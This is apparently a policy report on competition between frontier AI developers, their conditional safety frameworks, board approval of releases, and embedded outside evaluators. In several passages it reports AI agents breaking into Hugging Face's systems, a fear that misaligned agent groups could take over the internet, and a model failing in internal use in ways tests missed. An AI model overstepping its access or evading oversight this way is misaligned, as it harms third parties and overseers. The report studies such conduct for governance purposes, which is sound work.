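More rivals, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all make disaster more likely in this model. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team knows every team's capabilities, a leader with a narrow lead cuts its precautions until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, whereas a leader with a wide lead can be safe.

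Extra teams lower the danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then less likely to win. When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, every precaution slows a developer down, only the winner can cause a disaster, and no regulator, court or customer rewards safety. In reality, developers have so far shared the market, and a company in third place can cause an accident too. But if self-improving AI gave one company a lasting lead, the single-winner assumption would be more realistic.

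The model gives no reason to keep safety incidents secret. In it, information about capability raises the risk, and the teams already know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are. Real developers lack that exact knowledge, so news of a rival's accident might make them more careful. Publishing capability test scores is closer to the kind of disclosure that raises risk in the model, although developers advertise those scores anyway.

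### Money already committed

Developers commit to buying computing power years before they know what their models will earn. Anthropic alone entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Spread evenly over ten years, that sum would come to about $1 billion a week.

If Anthropic delayed a model, it could still use those computers to serve customers with older models or to do safety research. But customers can switch to a competitor with a better model, and then Anthropic has to pay for the computers with less revenue.

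Stock market listings may add to the pressure. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while it was preparing to go public. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November. Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors have bet on fast development and will not let the companies slow down.

The first test of that prediction contradicted it. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, and its shares rose by roughly 7 percent, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have seen caution as good for business, or thought the delay too short to matter. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption also circulated that weekend, so the announcement may not explain the whole rise. A single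 day's trading can't show how shareholders would react to a year's delay that sent customers to competitors.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers could escape the prisoner's dilemma by committing themselves in advance. Their published safety frameworks set rules for which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks looked at first like such commitments, but later versions made some of the promises depend on what competitors do.

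Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says the public goals in its new safety roadmaps are not hard commitments.

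This argument follows the logic of the payoff table and is reasonable. But Anthropic concedes in the same document that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before keeping it had required any sacrifice. The company also judges for itself whether its presence at the frontier makes the world safer, and it has an interest in believing that it does.

GovAI, an AI governance research group, first reacted rather negatively to the revision, but its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. The company also promised to match competitors' protections if they were more effective and it could adopt them at similar cost. It has made further commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such promises could help both developers in the payoff table to wait,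 provided that each can check what the other is doing.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to loosen its requirements when a rival is careless: if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI may do this only if the overall level of risk does not increase. That condition is less strict than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk. In May 2026 the company added a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, but its announcement described the older framework as still its foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

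In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind likewise said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. If all three companies applied such conditions, one reckless competitor could give them all grounds to relax their commitments, and each would decide for itself whether the competitor had been reckless enough.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and phrases such as "may consider"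 left companies free to decide when to pause. The scores measure only what companies had written down in 2025, so they would miss any good practice that was undocumented.

The law gives developers a further reason to be vague. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A developer can therefore lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The maximum fine for a violation is also only one ten-thousandth of the $10 billion that the release in the first example would earn.

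### September 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September. Within a week its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported both events, and that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

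On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. The plan had three steps:

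1. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The other chief executives responded warmly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right." Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details still needed work. President Trump rejected the idea and, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), portrayed it as handing China an advantage.

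These statements are weak evidence of restraint. In the payoff table, both developers sincerely prefer the outcome in which both wait, and both release anyway. Until someone can enforce a general slowdown, a developer can praise one without having to slow down. The leading company would also gain the most from an equal slowdown, because it would keep its lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

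Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than agreeing with an essay. Days before Amodei published his essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

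The partial pause after the Hugging Face attack gives some support to OpenAI's reply, but it came after an accident, when slowing down is easiest to justify. Robinson was well placed to see how the company prepared its safety reports, though one person's verdict on a culture is hard to check. Resignations can push a company to change, since it competes for a small number of skilled researchers, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next release.

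### Two cases of restraint

Developers have sometimes held back models when no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. In June Amodei cited the model in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as proof that frontier AI could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

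The decision shows that a company can forgo sales for safety, but several things made it easier than it looks. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in this area, and in the race model a company with a wide lead can take precautions without falling behind. The danger was easy to demonstrate, and some of the harm would have fallen on the company's own customers. Anthropic could still offer the model to a select group, which earned it goodwill from governments and banks. A company three months behind, with a model whose dangers were speculative, would have had much less reason to wait.

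The November delay is a better test, because Anthropic had close competitors and no incident had forced it to act. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

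Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens. This may be a stronger sign of commitment than the delay, because reassigning that many skilled people slows work on later models too.

Anthropic's own proposals show how much competition still limits what it will do alone. Amodei suggested that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei suggested for all developers. Nothing prevents Anthropic from ending the trial if a rival overtakes it.

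Some critics think even the full proposal is far too small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay announcing these plans a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, even a developer with sincere leaders could not provide it alone.

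### Customers, courts and insurers

Trust has commercial value. A bank will hesitate to give an AI agent access to its accounts if the developer's last agent broke into someone else's computers. Amodei has long argued that a careful company can succeed in the market and make others compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Customer trust encourages restraint most for faults that customers can see and that hurt them directly, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes files. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers, and they can't easily tell which developer offers it. Even a buyer who cares about safety may choose the more capable model if its dangers are hard to see. Trust therefore supports restraint less once a careful company's product falls behind its rivals'.

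Lawsuits make a developer pay for harm to people who are not its customers, or whom it would rather not compensate. They can also change its behaviour quickly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. About a week later the company announced parental controls, which it introduced in September. It may already have been working on them, but the lawsuit gave it a strong reason to hurry.

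The sums can also be large. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is only 0.15 percent of the loss in the $1 trillion example. The authors could also show which books the company had copied, whereas the victims of a cyberattack might struggle to prove which model the attackers had used, or that the attack would have been impossible without it.

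Courts are therefore better at deterring frequent, moderate and traceable harm than a rare catastrophe. They also act after the harm, perhaps years later, when the executives who approved the release may have left. Stricter liability rules would help victims win, but they can't make a company pay more than it owns.

Mandatory insurance could make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. If the law required the developer in the first example to insure against the whole $1 trillion, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 billion to break even. The developer would earn only $10 billion from the release, so it would wait. If it spent $5 billion on safety and halved the risk, its premium would fall by $10 billion, so the safety work it previously skipped would save more than it cost.

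But no private insurer could cover a loss that size, and nobody has the accident records needed to set a reliable premium. Some insurers would rather avoid AI altogether. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. If insurance is voluntary, a developer can also choose not to buy it.

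American law handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. It caps their total liability and leaves Congress to decide who pays for the rest. A scheme like this for AI would give developers a reason to prevent accidents that cost less than the cap, and insurers a reason to inspect developers. With a $300 billion cap, however, the premium in the example would again be only about $6 billion, and the developer would release the model.

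## What a board's approval of a deployment can and cannot establish

A company's directors can block a bad release beforehand, whereas lawsuits mostly penalize the developer after the release has done harm. Developers therefore often mention their boards when asked who could stop them. But few have promised to wait for board approval before releasing a model.

### What counts as approval

Board approval means that a company may not deploy a model until its board, or a board committee, has agreed. Several weaker arrangements sound similar. If executives only have to consult the board, they can go ahead despite its objections. If they only have to notify it, the directors learn what the executives have already decided. A board with a power of reversal can order the company to withdraw a model after release.

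These arrangements differ in what happens if the directors do nothing, perhaps because they are busy or do not understand the evidence. The release waits if the company needs their approval, but goes ahead under the other arrangements.

A deployment also gets harder to reverse over time. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although customers may have built products on it by then. Once the company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

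### Who decides at each developer

OpenAI has two boards, one for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and one for the company that builds and sells the models. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Sam Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

The committee now has much stronger powers because OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to object to its October 2025 restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

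The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but has "full observation rights" at its meetings, Fortune (2025) reported. Within a year, the foundation also had to have a second director who was not on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, noted in September that OpenAI had not yet named one.

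OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes a different procedure. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board's committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) refers back to this procedure.

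So the framework lets directors reverse decisions, while in the later undertakings OpenAI promised them a right to approve decisions. The undertakings presumably prevail, since OpenAI gave them to a law enforcement officer. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore cannot tell which releases need the committee's agreement, or whether OpenAI must delay a release if the committee does not answer. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the older framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

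Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made deployment decisions. They then shared them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies instead on published Risk Reports.

According to GovAI, the board and the Trust must approve such a report in one special case, when Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk assessment, an argument that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report, and that the Trust must approve the reviewers the company selects.

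The other large developers have disclosed less. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework mentioned only "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without specifying them. Meta's referred to a leadership team, and xAI's left the decision procedure vague.

| Developer | Who takes the ordinary release decision | What the board can do, according to published documents |
|---|---|---|
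| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person | A foundation committee can halt a release and has a contractual approval right of unknown scope; the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve a Risk Report, along with the Trust, if the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind | Unspecified governance bodies | No defined role in releases |
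| Meta | A leadership team | No defined role in releases |
| xAI | Unclear | No defined role in releases |

### How the safety frameworks score on governance

A formal role for the board is unusual, according to scores that Stelling and colleagues gave in December 2025. They rated frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 percent if a framework did not mention the practice to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. One researcher initially assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

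The median developer scored 20 percent on governance. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the twelve would have scored 75 percent. That gap was wider than for any other part of the frameworks, perhaps because companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks but have mostly not done so. The median score was zero both for having an executive risk officer and for having a risk committee of managers.

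| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body besides the board | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% |

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90 percent for their board committees, but for different powers. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. OpenAI's score was based on the passage about reviewing and reversing decisions, because the researchers read only the frameworks, not the undertakings to the attorneys general.

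Naver also scored 7 percent on analysing risk. Its directors make the final decision on a release, but its framework describes almost no way for them to find out how dangerous the model is. And a score for a written commitment cannot show whether the committee is any good.

### What the law asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts seldom second-guess directors. Judges presume that directors acted honestly and on adequate information, and do not ask whether the decision was wise. Directors may also rely in good faith on what executives tell them. In 1985, however, the state's supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company, Trans Union, in a two-hour meeting without studying the contract. The legislature responded by letting companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness.

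In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company, Chancellor William Allen set out directors' duty to monitor, which requires them to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Under later rulings, they are liable only if they set up no such system or consciously ignore what it reveals. Either failure counts as bad faith, so a company cannot exempt its directors from liability for it. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

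Such suits rarely got past their first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. Shareholders obtained the board's records and found no committee for food safety and no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors heard about the subject when management chose to raise it. Zurn let the claims against the directors proceed. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

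A court would probably consider model safety just as central to a frontier developer. But directors can usually meet the duty by forming a committee, receiving regular reports and keeping minutes. Directors who do all this and then approve a disastrous model will probably not be liable. The law therefore gives them a stronger reason to follow a procedure than to judge the model correctly. When shareholders do win, the damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

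Plaintiffs also have a better chance if the company has broken a law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. One reason was that the plaintiffs had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds itself had acted illegally. California's SB 53 could make such suits easier to bring against directors of AI developers, because it penalises large developers for violating their own safety frameworks.

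### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than advisers thought it was worth. Its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had considered Musk unfit to run a public forum. Public benefit status is meant to let directors refuse in such a case.

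Delaware's public benefit corporation statute lets directors give up profit but hardly ever forces them to. It protects their decision about how to balance profit against other interests if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not decide something that no sensible person would approve. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a self-assessment, though it ends with comments from the Trust.

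Only shareholders, not users or accident victims, can sue to enforce the balance. They need 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A fairly small fund could meet that requirement in a listed company, but it would have to argue that the company had given profit too much weight, which most investors have little reason to do.

OpenAI's undertakings have a more suitable enforcer in the California Attorney General, who can take a dispute over them to court in San Francisco without owning shares, and may hire experts at the foundation's expense to review certain major transactions. None of this applies to xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

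### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of the models a developer wants to release are unsafe. Management finds 30 percent of the unsafe ones, reports them to the board and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe. The board hears about 30 of those and receives clean reports on the other 970 models, 70 of which are unsafe. After a clean report, the chance that a model is unsafe is

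70 / 970 = 7.2 percent.

The report lowers the estimated risk only from 10 to 7.2 percent. If the directors approve every model with a clean report, an outsider can learn nothing from their approval beyond what the report already shows.

Refusing more often does not by itself make a board's approval better evidence of safety. If the board rejected a tenth of the clean reports at random, it would approve 873 models, 63 of them unsafe, and the chance that an approved model is unsafe would still be 7.2 percent. Approval is better evidence only if directors reject unsafe models at a higher rate than safe ones, and for that they need information that management's report does not contain.

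The next table adds an outside evaluator who reports to the board and never raises a false alarm either.

| What the directors learn | Unsafe models approved, out of 1,000 proposed | Chance that an approved model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10% |
| Management's findings | 70 | 7.2% |
| The same, plus an evaluator who sees only management's material and finds nothing new | 70 | 7.2% |
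| The same, plus an evaluator who finds 60% of unsafe models, including all those that management finds | 40 | 4.3% |
| The same, plus an evaluator who finds 60% of unsafe models, whether or not management has found them | 28 | 3.0% |

An evaluator helps most by finding what management misses. To reduce the risk to 1 percent, the directors would have to learn about 91 of the 100 unsafe models.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even honest managers could have a low detection rate, since current tests can miss dangers that everyone is looking for. If management found 90 percent of unsafe models, a clean report would lower the risk to 1.1 percent, and board approval would be reassuring even if the directors added nothing.

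### What directors can find out in time

OpenAI's history suggests that directors can lack even basic information. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Executives may not have thought the release worth the board's attention because the company regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview, but it became one of the fastest-growing products ever.

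Directors also need help to use the information they get. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, although the foundation had hired people to give away money. In May 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The foundation may have oversight staff it has not announced. It is also unknown whether the committee heard of the warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face.

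Without staff, directors have very little time for each model. If four part-time directors each spent two full days on a release, they would give it eight person-days. By the earlier calculation, that is about 2 percent of the time the AI Office's safety unit could spend on a release, and even that unit would be stretched.

Few directors could judge a technical evaluation themselves. Kolter, a professor of machine learning, can, but colleagues who defer to him don't provide a further check. A director without technical training can still ask which tests the model failed, who objected to the release and what the company would lose by waiting a month. Executives who expect those questions may prepare better answers, or delay a weak proposal before the board sees it.

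### Use before approval

A company's staff may have been using a model for weeks before the directors consider a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

Internal use therefore gave OpenAI evidence that no test had supplied, which is a reason to allow some internal use before deciding whether to release a model. But it also exposes the company's own systems to the model before the board has approved anything. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases. The older framework covers more, including internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

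In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. A board could also require its own approval at that stage, or before staff give a new model access to important systems. If it did this for hundreds of small decisions, it would become a second management, so it would have to choose the few steps that are hardest to undo.

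### Directors with something to lose

A director who owns shares or does business with the company may lose money by refusing a release. According to Not For Private Gain, two directors who joined both of OpenAI's boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer may care about safety but also wants the newest model and a good relationship with its supplier. OpenAI promised California that most of the company's directors would be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies.

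Anthropic's founders have large financial stakes and much of the power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the structure in the company's October filing would give its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust would still elect most of the directors. This could protect the company from investors who want faster releases, but not from a mistake that the founders and the Trust's directors make together.

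Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. They would have to see the board refuse a release in a quarter when the company was short of money, because they cannot learn this from a filing.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and three of the four directors had agreed to step down from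 the board.

The directors had full legal authority, and their duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. They failed because the company could hardly have continued without its staff. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees' financial stakes can therefore weaken a board even if its directors have none.

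But the episode was not a dispute over approving a particular model. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not result from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave the public and the staff almost no explanation, so a better-prepared board might have kept more support.

Later testimony supports both the directors' complaint and the criticism of how they acted on it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of its evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever also said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors again criticised Altman's honesty at the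 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that one director who had voted for the dismissal suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

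Anthropic's board could face a similar problem. Delaware law would let its directors dismiss the chief executive for safety reasons even if they expected the share price to fall, provided they had weighed the shareholders' interests. But they could not make the other co-founders or the researchers stay.

Delaying a model is much less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive. Kolter testified at the same trial that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a frontier developer's directors can say no and be obeyed. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the delays affected or for how long, so they may have been short and cost the company little.

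### What boards can do that outsiders cannot

Kolter's committee did not need a court order or new statute to delay a model. It can act on a suspicion, whereas a regulator usually has to show that a company has broken a rule. Directors can read trade secrets, security reports and plans for unreleased models without the legal negotiations an outsider would face. They can also change executives' pay, fund more safety research or tell the company to prepare a slower schedule.

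Directors also risk their reputations and, in principle, their money. The Boeing settlement shows how seldom they pay it themselves, but years of litigation are still unpleasant. A conscientious board may do more good than a distant regulator with more expertise, because the board hears of a problem in time and can act the same day.

Boards therefore have strong authority and a strong right to information, but they are weaker on independence and on understanding the information they receive. A developer can improve its board's independence and understanding without waiting for a law.

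### How to make approval informative

In the Bayesian example, the risk fell furthest when the board heard from an evaluator who found different problems than management did. Directors could arrange this by meeting evaluators and internal safety staff without executives present. The New York Stock Exchange already requires audit committees to meet separately with a company's outside auditors. Directors would also need a few technical staff of their own who did not report to the chief executive and could read the evidence before the meeting.

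A written record of dissent would show whether anyone had really tested the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner and to be challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release. The record should show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. An outside supervisor would see the full record, including the objectors' names, and the public would get a summary. Objections should be recorded before the decision, because one added afterwards could not have changed it.

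Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about a model connected with the Deployment Safety Board, an internal review body. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the company "to set strong precedents" for more powerful ones, which is a reason to insist on procedure even when little is at stake.

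Developers could also publish how many releases their directors considered, changed, delayed and refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative about control than the number of outright stops. If a committee approved 20 models out of 20 without any changes, outsiders would at least know to ask whether management had been very careful or the committee had added nothing.

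A drill could help answer that question. An evaluator could give the committee realistic but invented sets of test results, each with a serious flaw, and see how many flaws the directors noticed. If they caught three out of ten, they would be no better than the management in the Bayesian example. Directors might take more care in a drill than in a routine review, so the results would probably overstate how many flaws they usually catch.

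More scrutiny could also make directors too cautious. If a bad outcome ruined the directors who had approved a model, their safest choice would be to refuse every model, including those that would have done a lot of good. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge directors by what they knew and how they handled objections. A director who had answered a warning in writing, with good reasons, could defend the decision even if the model later caused harm.

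## Evaluators and auditors who depend on the developer for pay or access

In the example of the clean reports, a board learned most from an outside evaluator who found problems that management had missed. Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But each company chose its evaluators, decides what they see and can remove parts of what they write.

### Evaluators, auditors and supervisors

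An evaluator measures what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, as an accountant does with reported profits. A supervisor can also act on what it finds. The table compares evaluators of frontier AI with auditors and supervisors in finance, where both roles are long established.

| | Evaluator of frontier AI | Financial auditor | Bank supervisor |
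|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors or the developer, sometimes with free computing instead of money | The audited company | The state, or the banks through compulsory fees |
| Who grants access | The developer, by contract | The company, because the law requires listed companies to have an audit | The law |
| What it may publish | What the contract allows | An opinion in a standard form | What the law allows; most findings stay confidential |
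| What it can stop | Nothing | Nothing directly, though a company can hardly sell shares to the public without an audit | Payments to shareholders, risky business or, at worst, the whole bank |

American banks pay for much of their own supervision, but they cannot punish a strict examiner by withholding the fee. An AI evaluator can be more dependent than a bank examiner even if it takes no money from the developer, because the developer can end its access.

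In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors and named METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is correct as a description of METR's powers. A bank examiner who finds hidden losses can order the bank to deal with them, but METR can only write about what it finds.

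### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how well the company monitors its agents. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but its point about timing is sound.

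Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive it and that the company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the six-member METR team had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

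OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Redaction and delay | Payment and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
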